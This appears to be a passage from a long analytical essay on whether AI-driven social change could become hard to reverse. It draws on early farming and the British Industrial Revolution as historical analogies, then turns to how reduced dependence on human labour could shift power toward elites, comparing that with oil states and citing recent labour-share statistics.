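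New groups may also come to depend on the course and defend it. In Britain, the rights of wagon owners made coal wagons expensive to replace. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a network of large technology companies, investors, research organisations and government agencies formed around AI in the United States. The US government sees this network as critical to its lead in AI and to its military strength. A proposal to use much less AI would therefore meet opposition from powerful organisations, whatever its merits. They might be right to object, since some would be defending services that people value.

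### When recognition comes too late

The argument holds only if, by the time people recognise the problem, reversing course would cost more than those able to do it are willing to bear. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a page of research notes, gives a similar condition for technologies. Staying with an old technology is stable unless the present value of the future gains from a new one exceeds the cost of switching.

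To illustrate how much delay could matter, suppose that reversing a course would cost 1% of a year's national income today and that this cost doubles every two years.

| Years of delay | Cost of reversal (% of a year's national income) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 32 |

If a government and its voters are willing to pay up to 5% to reverse course, they can still do so after four years but not after six. A limit of 10% gives them only two more years. After ten years, the cost would far exceed both limits.

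The result depends heavily on how fast the cost of leaving grows. If it doubled every ten years instead, a ten-year delay would raise it only to 2%, and late recognition would do little harm. Nobody has measured this rate for AI, and it probably differs between a school's choice of tutor and a country's system of government. The cost is probably still low for most firms, but that is weak evidence of how fast it will rise.

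Spain's railway tracks have a different width from those of France, which has become more of a burden as Spain's economy has grown more closely tied to the rest of the European Union. People know about the problem, but by Puffert's account, an estimated cost of $5 billion has ruled out conversion. In North America, by contrast, railways moved to a common width fairly quickly once demand for long-distance transport grew, partly because independent companies cooperated.

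A course can also be hard to reverse even when reversing it would benefit society overall, if those who could reverse it would receive too little of the benefit. Replacing the coal wagons would have benefited Britain as a whole, but the railways would have gained too little to make it worthwhile. Similarly, a town might gain from having people who can judge difficult claims, while each insurance office would lose money by training them.

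However, a course does not have to keep getting harder to leave. AI that writes software well could make it cheaper to move an office's records to a different system, and AI tutors could help train new claims handlers. People can also partly reverse a course. If a ministry had staff read one letter in twenty again, it would regain some of its knowledge of what citizens think, at a fraction of the cost of having staff read every letter.

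Jedlička objects more broadly that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. People who see their jobs or influence threatened may organise and resist, which could slow or divert the change before it becomes much harder to reverse. The outcome depends partly on whether that resistance begins while reversing course is still easy, though societies have sometimes done so even after it had become hard.

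## Farming and industry as historical analogies

Writers usually cite the adoption of farming or the Industrial Revolution as examples of social change that became hard to reverse before anyone understood it. In the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?*, the environmental campaigner Tony Lowes fears that people could "sleepwalk" into a way of life with AI that they never chose. The first farmers, Lowes writes, "did not vote for inequality, disease, and landlords". Farming does show how a change can become hard to reverse, but it began thousands of years before writing, so nobody knows what early farmers noticed. Industrial Britain left plenty of records, which show that people saw much of the harm early and later put some of it right.

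### The slow start of farming

Wild wheat and barley drop their seeds when they ripen. Domesticated varieties keep them until someone threshes the ears, which suits farmers but means the plant cannot spread without help. Wild ears leave smooth scars where they break, while domesticated ears leave rough ones, so archaeologists can tell from charred fragments how far domestication had gone.

Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, examined these scars at two sites in southern Jordan. Before 8700 BC, the villagers' barley and emmer wheat were still wild. When people were living at one of the sites again, between about 7500 and 7000 BC, both crops were largely domesticated. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* puts the full domestication of wheat and barley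 in southwest Asia at 3,000 to 4,000 years.

If the share of plants that kept their seeds rose steadily from 10% to 90% over 3,000 years, it would have risen by about two-thirds of a percentage point per 25-year generation, which is too little for any farmer to have noticed.

Larger grains can be misleading as an earlier sign of domestication. Whitlam and colleagues measured 228 barley grains, used carbon isotopes to estimate how much water the plants had received, and found that larger grains tended to come from better-watered plants. At the site with remains from both periods, the domesticated grains were only slightly larger on average than the wild ones. Even with laboratory analysis, specialists struggle to say when domestication began.

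Researchers also disagree about how quickly plants were domesticated. *Human-Plant Coevolution* describes how an older view that domestication was rapid gave way as the evidence grew richer. *When half is more than the whole* argues against the newer view that it was slow. It says seeds grew larger mainly as farmers improved crops they had already domesticated. If domestication was rapid, a few generations might have watched the plants change, but they still could not have foreseen what farming would lead to.

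### Were early farmers worse off?

Lowes repeats a common account, in which early farmers were often shorter, sicker and more overworked than the foragers before them. A plausible explanation is that a diet of a few staple crops can lack nutrients, and that infections spread easily when people live close to each other and to their animals. The geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race".

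But skeletons are hard to interpret because of a problem that the anthropologist James Wood and three colleagues named the osteological paradox in 1992. An illness usually leaves a mark on bones or teeth only if the person lives long enough for one to form. Suppose a disease strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the first, 60 die within days, without marks, and 40 survive with marks. In the second, 20 die within days, without marks, and 80 survive with marks. An archaeologist who later digs up all 200 skeletons finds marks on 40% of those from the first village and 80% of those from the second. The second village looks sicker, although twice as many of its children survived the disease.

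Cemeteries can also mislead when a population is growing. Such a population has many children, so its cemeteries hold many young skeletons even if each child's chance of survival has stayed the same.

Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing several signs, such as adult height, tooth decay and traces of infection. It is reasonable to think that many early farmers had worse health than foragers, but how large the difference was and how many centuries it lasted are much less certain than the popular account suggests.

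### Why it was hard to go back

Farming fed more people from the same land. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports that farming sites held between two and eight times as many people as foraging sites. At that ratio, a valley that fed 400 farmers would feed only 50 to 200 foragers, so if the valley gave up farming, at least half of the farmers would have to leave or starve. The first few families to plant crops could have gone back to foraging after a bad year, but once the population had grown, their descendants could not, even if they all preferred the old life.

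This is hardening in its simplest form. More food let more children survive, and more children needed more food.

Farming also made new kinds of rule possible, though much later. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the anthropologist James Scott argued that the earliest states grew up around cereals because officials could tax them easily. Grain ripens above ground at a predictable time, and officials can measure, store and transport it. The first states appeared thousands of years after the first domesticated cereals. By the time anyone could see that farming might lead to taxation, their ancestors had depended on it for more than a hundred generations.

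The delay between the start of farming and the first states fits the first two premises of the argument very well. It also weakens the link between farming and states, because people evidently farmed for thousands of years without being ruled by one. States required some further change, which people might have prevented without giving up farming.

### Societies that gave up cereals

Some societies did turn back from growing crops. The archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012) that people in Britain took up cereals in about 4000 BC and later largely dropped them. From about 3300 to 1500 BC, the period in which they built Stonehenge, they lived mainly by keeping animals.

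Stevens and Fuller (2015), in *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, estimated that by about 2350 BC the population of mainland Britain had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. They based this on more than 700 radiocarbon dates from crops and wild food plants, taking the number of dates from each period as a rough guide to how much of each food people ate and how many people there were. Cereals also became scarcer. Stevens and Fuller suspected that lower temperatures and changes in rainfall had made harvests unreliable.

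Stevens and Fuller were replying to Bishop, whose *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?* used Scottish evidence to challenge the idea that farming was generally abandoned. They accepted that farming on the Scottish islands lasted until about 2850 BC, but warned that stray grains often end up in older layers of soil. In their own study, 19% of the crop remains turned out to be far too young. A lack of charred grain can also be misleading. *Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery* reports traces of wheat in Scottish pots from about 3600 to 3300 BC, in a region where charred wheat is almost absent.

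Other kinds of evidence also suggest a broad decline. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, cite less tooth decay, more animal protein in the diet and the return of woodland in Britain. *First evidence for cattle traction in Middle Neolithic Ireland* describes a marked drop in Irish cereals between 3400 and 2500 BC. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* finds that forest grew back in the Paris Basin and Scandinavia around 3000 BC, probably over abandoned fields and pastures.

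In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that people moved in and out of farming for thousands of years, and that taking it up was not a trap. The British case partly supports them, because people on the mainland did without much grain for about nine hundred years but kept their cattle and pigs. They could give up one part of farming without giving up the rest.

This reversal, though, offers little reassurance to anyone hoping to undo a mistake. It was hardly a free choice if bad harvests forced it on people, and it came with the loss of most of the population. Their way of life did not last either. According to Armit and Reich, people arriving from the Continent from about 2450 BC replaced some 93% of Britain's gene pool, and cereals slowly returned.

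### Wages in industrial Britain

Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that the industrialists of Britain's Industrial Revolution were growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that he was largely right about the period. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, however, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

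In Allen's explanation, new machines first made investment more profitable. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Owners received a growing share of national income and saved part of it, which paid for more machines and buildings. By about 1850, investment had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise in line with output.

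Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national income. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work.

| | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output per worker, 1780–1840 | 46% | 38% |
| Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | 12% | 18% |
| Labour share in 1800 | 56% | 56% |
| Labour share in 1860 | 44% | 60% |

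Wages could lag behind output while the labour share held up if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Suppose a mill hand earns 10 shillings a week for making 20 yards of cloth, which sell for a shilling a yard. The wage is half of the 20 shillings the cloth sells for. A new machine then doubles output to 40 yards, and the price of cloth halves. The cloth still sells for 20 shillings in total, so a wage of 10 shillings is still half. But the mill hand is hardly better off, because most of the wage goes on bread, which costs as much as before.

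Much of the gain in this example goes to whoever buys the cloth, and many of Britain's customers were abroad. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840.

Crafts also points out that the population was growing much faster than before. In earlier times, growth on that scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise in wages was a good result. Crafts concludes that economists who want a precedent for machines sharply reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

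Allen and Crafts agree that the average worker's living standards rose slowly for decades, but they disagree about whether owners gained at workers' expense. Crafts has the better data on that question. The industrial case is therefore stronger evidence that workers waited a long time for large gains than that workers as a whole lost out.

Some workers certainly did lose. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) describes the handloom weavers, who wove cotton at home. Spinning machines came first, and the weavers benefited because yarn became cheaper. Then factories brought in weaving machines, and the weavers' pay and conditions collapsed. The weavers could not have predicted this from their early gains. An insurance clerk who settles twice as many claims with an AI system's help may be in the same position as a weaver when yarn first became cheap.

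### What people saw at the time

The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machines would help workers. He later changed his mind, probably because of what was happening in the textile industry, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Parliament heard evidence about factory conditions in the early 1830s, and in 1845 Engels published a book about the workers' distress. These people recognised the harm while it was still going on.

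They were much worse at seeing where the change was heading. Allen notes that Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx all expected real wages to stay roughly constant. Ricardo and Malthus thought any rise would lead people to have more children, whose competition for work would eventually push wages back down. Marx thought machines would keep reducing the need for workers. By the time he published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, wages had been rising for about a quarter of a century, according to Allen's figures.

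Ricardo and Malthus had some excuse for overlooking the growth in output per worker. Crafts estimates that it was slightly less than 0.4% a year before 1830, or about 4% over ten years, which a few bad harvests could easily hide.

The name "industrial revolution" also came late. French writers were using it by the 1820s and 1830s, and Engels used it in 1845. It became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, about fifty years after the period it usually describes ended.

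So in this case people were late to recognise the scale and direction of the change, and above all the prosperity that came later. This weakens its use as a warning about unnoticed harm, because contemporaries saw the harm more clearly than the rest of the change, perhaps because it had victims in particular towns and trades.

### Clocks and the working day

Changes in habits of mind may be harder to see than falling wages. *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (Thompson, 1967) describes how British workers came to live by the clock. In farming and fishing communities, people timed their work by the task, milking cows when the cows needed it and going to sea with the tide, and they did not separate work sharply from the rest of life. In Madagascar, "a rice-cooking" could mean half an hour.

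Once an employer pays by the hour, the worker's day divides into the employer's time and the worker's own. Thompson writes that time "is not passed but spent". Employers enforced the new hours with bells, fines and clocks, and some cheated. A former factory boy from Dundee recalled that managers often put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and that workers were afraid to carry a watch.

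Schools taught the same discipline. In 1770, William Temple proposed sending poor children to workhouses at age four and keeping them busy for at least twelve hours a day. He hoped they would grow so used to constant work that they would come to enjoy it.

Thompson sums up the result across three generations of factory workers. Employers taught the first generation that time mattered. The second formed committees to campaign for a ten-hour day. The third went on strike for extra pay for overtime. These workers fought hard and often won, but they "had accepted the categories of their employers". They argued about how many hours to work and for what pay, and seldom questioned whether life should be divided into hours at all.

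The shift to clock time is the part of the industrial case closest to the argument's concern with identity, since it also affected what people thought worth complaining about. But factories may not have caused it. Paul Glennie and Nigel Thrift, in *Shaping the Day* (2009), argue that people in England and Wales widely used clock time centuries earlier, in markets, churches and curfews. In a review, the historian Roger Ekirch found this persuasive but thought the book understated how many country people still told the time from shadows and animals. Birth (2022), in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time*, also calls Thompson's picture incomplete. Thompson doubted that the new discipline ever fully took hold, and noted that irregular hours survived in London and the great ports into the twentieth century.

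If Glennie and Thrift are right, the factories strengthened a habit that had been spreading since the Middle Ages. That would make the change even slower, and harder to attribute to any one technology.

### What people put right

Several groups helped correct the harm. In Allen's account, owners did so unintentionally, because their investment eventually raised the demand for workers. Workers campaigned for shorter hours, and in 1847 Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive, in 1846, and cheap American grain lowered food prices further after 1870. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854, London built new sewers, and Parliament passed a Public Health Act in 1875.

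Kishtainy (2025) explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that technology takes over some tasks and creates others, such as those of engineers and telephone operators. The creation of new tasks grew stronger in the later nineteenth century and pushed wages up, but it did not save the handloom weavers. In the middle of the century, many of those in Manchester were still working eighteen-hour days for collapsing pay.

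All these corrections improved industrial life without ending it. By 1820, Britain's population was growing by more than 1% a year, fast enough to increase by three-quarters in fifty years. The pre-industrial economy could not have supported that many people at the same standard of living, so population growth prevented a return to it, as it had for farmers. Few people wanted to return anyway once wages were rising.

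Climate change, another consequence of industry, fits the whole argument much better than wages do. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet. Most governments took warming seriously only about a century later, when nearly everything in their economies ran on fossil fuels. People are still working to reverse that dependence, at great cost.

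### "History is not reassuring"

The recent essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues from cases like these that the largest technological changes have usually harmed most of the people who lived through them, even when later generations benefited. The transition to AI would therefore probably do harm at first too. The essay estimates the odds of this for futures that turn out fairly well. If people who welcome radical technology agree in 2040 that superintelligent AI has brought at least a moderately good future, it puts the odds at 2 to 1, or about 67%, that there will also be wide agreement that some earlier period was clearly worse than having no AI.

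The comparison with farming and industry is one very good reason not to be complacent about AI. Farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods. The serious problems came later, through indirect effects, so AI's benefits so far are weak evidence about how the rest of the transition will go. The handloom weavers' experience supports this.

The evidence that major technological changes generally harm most of the people first affected is weaker than the evidence for farming and industry. For other examples, the essay relies on ChatGPT's list of the five largest technological transformations, which added writing, ironworking, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When asked neutrally about their early effects, ChatGPT mentioned only benefits. When then asked whether there was "a plausible case" that each had harmed most of the people first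 affected, it gave one for all five. The essay acknowledges that this was a leading question, and a plausible case can be made for many false claims.

Some of the historical claims are also too strong. The essay says, without a source, that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. That can hardly be right, because the population included children, farmworkers and servants. It also says that farming greatly worsened health for about ten thousand years, without addressing how hard it is to judge health from skeletons. One reader commented that crowded cities and child labour were older than industry, and that electricity and the telephone brought quick benefits with few harms.

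The essay does list technologies that helped almost at once, including vaccines, sanitation, infection control, refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles. Whether these count as cases makes a large difference to the estimated probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one to the number of cases that turned out a certain way and divides by the total number of cases plus two.

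| Cases counted | Harmful at first | Estimated chance that the next is |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| The essay's five transformations | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| Those five and the six helpful technologies | 5 of 11 | 46% |

The historical estimate is 46% or 86%, depending on which cases the writer includes. The rule also treats the cases as independent, which they are not, because writing and ironworking developed in societies that already farmed. The essay sensibly suggests choosing cases by who benefits first. Technologies that change production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful first, while vaccines and washing machines help their users directly. AI seems to belong mostly to the first group, though an AI tutor or an AI that finds a cure would belong to the second. But the essay drew this distinction from the same few cases it is meant to explain, so those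 cases cannot be used to test it.

Its estimate of how long the bad period might last is weaker still. The bad period lasted 10,000 years for farming and about 100 for industry, so the next might last one year if the period shrinks a hundredfold each time, but two data points fit almost any trend. A bad period of one year would also be a crisis that everyone noticed, which is a different danger from slow change.

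### What so few cases can prove

People who expect AI to go well cite the same history. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, observes that two centuries of major technological advances have not led to widespread job losses or social instability. This can be true of the two centuries as a whole even though the handloom weavers were ruined. Much of the disagreement between ITIF and the essay is about whose lives to count, because the essay looks at the people who lived through a change and ITIF looks at the eventual outcome.

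Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers a different reassurance, that past disruptions "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". One of the examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Makrehchi writes that states and markets absorbed it, but it helped to destroy the Aztec and Inca states. Any disruption will look governable if we count only the societies that survived to adapt.

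Farming and industry are also a biased sample for judging how reversible change is. They are famous because they changed nearly everything, while inventions that people took up, disliked and dropped get less attention. A list of famous revolutions therefore makes change look harder to reverse than it usually is. The British who gave up cereals are a rare known case of reversal, which archaeologists happened to find.

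One clear historical example would refute the claim that people would always turn back from a course that made them worse off, and population growth under farming comes close to being one. Historical cases can also suggest what to look for with AI, such as whether the early winners in a trade are likely to be the later losers, but they cannot provide a reliable probability of a similar outcome.

The most important limit of the farming and industrial analogies is that people remained necessary in both cases. Early states needed farmers to grow grain, and factories needed workers. In Allen's model, wages recovered because more machinery raised the demand for workers. That may not happen if the new machinery can do the workers' jobs as well. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* adds that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for their share. Pushing for it is harder once employers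 can manage without them.

Kishtainy thinks that people will stay necessary for a long time because much of the economy is physical work, such as cutting hair and comforting crying toddlers. That may be right, and if so, the industrial precedent remains useful. But whether it is right depends on what AI and robots can do, which we cannot determine from the history of steam engines.

Handloom weavers come closest to the missing case. Employers stopped needing their skill, and the trade died out. But their children could look for work in factories, on the railways and in offices, where employers still needed them.

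## Power: what happens when institutions need people less

The worry about power is that with advanced AI, employers would need far fewer people, and so would governments.

### Influence through dependence

People who do something an institution needs can threaten to stop doing it. Suppose a claims handler's work is worth £300 a day to an insurance office. If the office can find nobody else, the handler can ask for a good part of that £300. If an AI system can do the same work for £20 a day, the office has little reason to pay a person more than that. The handler then has almost no bargaining power, even though the work is as useful as before.

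Governments also need people. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly traced much of Europe's political development to the cost of war. Rulers needed money, supplies and soldiers, and the people who could provide them bargained for assemblies and rights in return. Kulveit and colleagues apply this to modern states, which built schools and widened the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. States also need most people to obey the law and pay taxes without being forced.

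Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) why this kind of pressure might lead to democracy. A crowd that threatens revolt can win a promise of reform, but the elite can break the promise once the crowd has gone home. Voting rights are harder to take back, so people demand them while they are strong. The elite gives in if democracy would be less bad for it than repression or a revolution.

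Industrialisation gave elites less to lose from democracy, because voters can divide up a landlord's estate more easily than a factory, and factory owners benefited from schools that taxpayers paid for. It also made repression harder, because workers lived close together in cities, armies relied on conscripts, and a strike in one trade could halt several others. Advanced AI might reverse both changes, as these invented figures illustrate.

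| Cost to the elite | Industrial economy | Highly automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting democracy | 20 | 40 |
| Ruling by force | 30 | 10 |

The elite is better off accepting democracy in the industrial economy but ruling by force in the automated one. In the automated economy, many voters have no wages and would vote for higher taxes on owners, so the elite loses more under democracy. It also loses less by using force, because machines can replace both the workers who strike and the soldiers who disobey.

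The theory leaves a lot out. India, for example, became a democracy when most of its people were poor farmers. Being needed also doesn't always give people influence. Slaves had little, even though their owners needed them. After the Black Death made workers scarce across Europe, many in England won higher wages and more freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. To have influence, people must also be able to withhold what an institution needs, usually by leaving or organising.

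Still, the worry does not depend on this theory alone. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews competing explanations for the rise of democracy and concludes that the automation of work and rising inequality are the greatest threats to it. Automated armies and cheaper repression would add to the danger.

### What automation removes

People would first lose bargaining power at work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that strikes achieve less when an employer can replace workers with AI, and that an industry many people refuse to work in could run on AI. People would also have less influence as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If most income went elsewhere, firms would produce more for whoever received it.

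This loss might come after a period of gains. Suppose a job has ten steps and machines learn to do nine of them very cheaply. The tenth step then limits how much anyone can produce, so the people who can do it may earn more than ever, until a machine can do that too. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would be poor evidence that workers' position was secure, just as the early gains of the handloom weavers were poor evidence of their security.

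Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thought AI would most likely replace everyone except highly skilled workers, who would gain. Research at the time suggested that low-paid jobs were most at risk. But Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, noted in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that better-educated and better-paid workers have turned out to be more exposed to generative AI. The group that keeps its bargaining power may be smaller than Boix expected, or made up of different people.

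Governments would also depend less on people's taxes. A government that relies on income tax has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies, that reason would weaken. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Carvalho presents this as a "tail risk", an outcome that is unlikely but very bad. Boix makes the milder prediction that firms with few employees may resist paying for schools that no longer supply them with workers.

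Armies and police forces are the most dangerous case. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had been shooting at protesters for the tsar mutinied and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. According to Kulveit and colleagues, needing soldiers and police restrains a government in two ways. It cannot mistreat the part of the population they come from too badly, and they may refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints.

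Carvalho mentions the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, who did lose their military importance. Conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat even the best swordsmen, so the state no longer needed the samurai as a class. It abolished their privileges, and when some of them rebelled in 1877, a conscript army beat them. Most other Japanese people probably gained from this, because the state now needed commoners instead. If AI replaced conscripts, the state might not need any other group of people in their place.

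*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 forum post, calls military automation the most speculative of the changes it discusses. Autonomous forces would still need people to supply and maintain them. But a thousand technicians are easier to watch and to pay well than a million soldiers, so a ruler who needs only the technicians is easier to protect from mutiny.

AI also makes it easier for governments to watch their populations. Boix explains that dictators usually know little about what their subjects think, because people hide their opinions out of fear. Surveillance lets a government find its opponents early and punish them without provoking the rest of the population. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017. Digital technology also helps protesters organise, but Boix found little evidence that it had helped them turn dictatorships into democracies.

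Finally, governments would need fewer officials. Officials can object to a cruel policy, make an exception or tell a journalist, while an AI system that follows instructions does none of these. Citizens could easily prefer the AI system, though, because it might take fewer bribes and treat people more consistently. Developers could preserve some of this restraint on governments by building AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but much would then depend on who decides what the systems refuse.

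### A smaller share of a larger economy

People could lose much of their influence without becoming poorer. Suppose AI triples a country's output while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 20%. For simplicity, assume that workers own nothing and owners do no paid work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 20% |
| Workers' total pay | 60 | 60 |
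| Owners' income | 40 | 240 |

Workers earn as much as before, but their share of total income has fallen by two-thirds because owners' income has grown sixfold. This is relative disempowerment, and looking only at workers' earnings would miss it. If each group gives 1% of its income to political campaigns, workers still give 0.6, but owners' contributions have risen from 0.4 to 2.4.

A smaller share can also make people worse off in absolute terms, if they need something in fixed supply. Suppose the country has 100 plots of land and each group spends a tenth of its income on them. At first, total spending on land is 10, each plot costs 0.1, and the 6 that workers spend buys 60 plots. After the change, total spending is 30, each plot costs 0.3, and the same 6 buys only 20.

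Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could end in absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop making goods for customers with so little to spend.

Such an economy could afford to prevent this. In the example, a 10% tax on owners' income would raise 24, enough to increase workers' incomes by 40%. Workers would therefore face hardship on that scale only if the government was unwilling to act or unable to collect the tax, so their loss of political influence matters more than their loss of pay.

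### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already rely on money that does not come from their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares their situation with a future AI economy. The title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that oil and minerals can leave a country worse governed. Hundreds of books and articles have examined this idea, according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, and many researchers argue that oil makes a state more likely to suffer autocracy, civil conflict and slow growth.

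Drago and Laine argue that a government that can sell oil gains little by educating its people or helping them start businesses. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to be in the same position, and suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, most of them rich. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from taxes on AI companies and other businesses approached those levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that AI had begun to have the same effect as oil.

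Oil states differ greatly, though. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109.

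Eibl and Hertog think that rulers of oil states share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers with advanced AI would have less to fear, because they could detect plots early and put down uprisings with drones. If Drago and Laine are right, Oman's example gives little reason to expect such rulers to share their wealth.

Norway does better on both wealth and freedom. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen, and it has remained a democracy. But it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

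The comparison has weaknesses. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many other ways to show what good institutions achieve. Many oil states are also in the Middle East, where the effects of oil are hard to separate from those of the region's history. And an oilfield keeps its value, at least for a while, when someone finds oil elsewhere, whereas an AI company can quickly lose customers to a cheaper or better rival. Strong competition would pass much of the benefit to users and leave less profit for anyone to live on.

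In other respects, AI could have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. Oil states still need people to run the wells, staff the ministries and guard the palace.

The citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates may be the closest existing example of relative disempowerment. They are rich and the state provides for them generously, but they cannot vote their rulers out. Their situation shows that people can live comfortably without much power, but not that a democratic country would end up the same way, because these citizens never could vote their rulers out.

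### What the figures show so far

American workers received 52.8% of the output of businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share in records going back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. On that measure, 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

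Most of the fall in the US business labour share happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Boix cites research that found an average fall in the labour share of five percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. The US business figures show a long decline, although Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the American labour share had stayed close to 60% for over a century.

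The decline has sped up, however. The share fell by 1.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and by 1.6% in the year to the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. It rose by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter, barely above the average of 2.1% since 1947.

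Prices seem to explain more of the recent fall. The labour cost of producing a unit of output rose by 1.4% that year while the labour share fell by 1.8%, so businesses' prices must have risen by about 3.3%. Much of the extra money went to profits. AI could still have contributed without taking over people's work, for example by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power.

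In a November speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr listed three explanations researchers have offered for the long decline in labour's share of US income. Technology may have reduced demand for workers, fewer companies may dominate each industry, and workers may have lost bargaining power. Part of the decline also comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital.

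Layoffs are also hard to interpret, because a company that blames AI for job cuts may be right, or may prefer that explanation to admitting that it hired too many people. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study, led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, of a reported 16% decline in entry-level jobs exposed to AI. Hiring conditions for these jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and nearly half the decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and colleagues thought that rising interest rates and cuts at large technology companies were more likely causes than AI. In July 2026, Barr saw little evidence that AI was displacing workers across the economy, but some evidence that it had made certain jobs harder for young people to enter.

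For people who keep their jobs, the work may be changing. Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than twenty companies for *Humans in the Loop*, an MIT report based on interviews and meetings with managers, technical staff and workers. Where companies used generative AI, employees increasingly supervised tasks instead of doing them. Some customer service staff now monitor customers' conversations with a chatbot.

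People who supervise automated systems can be in a strong position or a weak one. Armstrong and Shah point out that operators of nuclear plants and aerospace systems tend to have interesting, well-paid jobs, while people who oversee factory machines often earn less than other workers. The difference probably depends on how hard the supervisor is to replace. If the insurance office's AI system settles claims and anyone can learn to approve the results in a week, the people approving them have little bargaining power.

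The MIT study found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills employers required, and that employers had a lot of choice in how they used it. The study covered mostly large companies at an early stage, and Google helped fund it. It therefore shows how some jobs are changing, but cannot show whether workers in general are losing influence.

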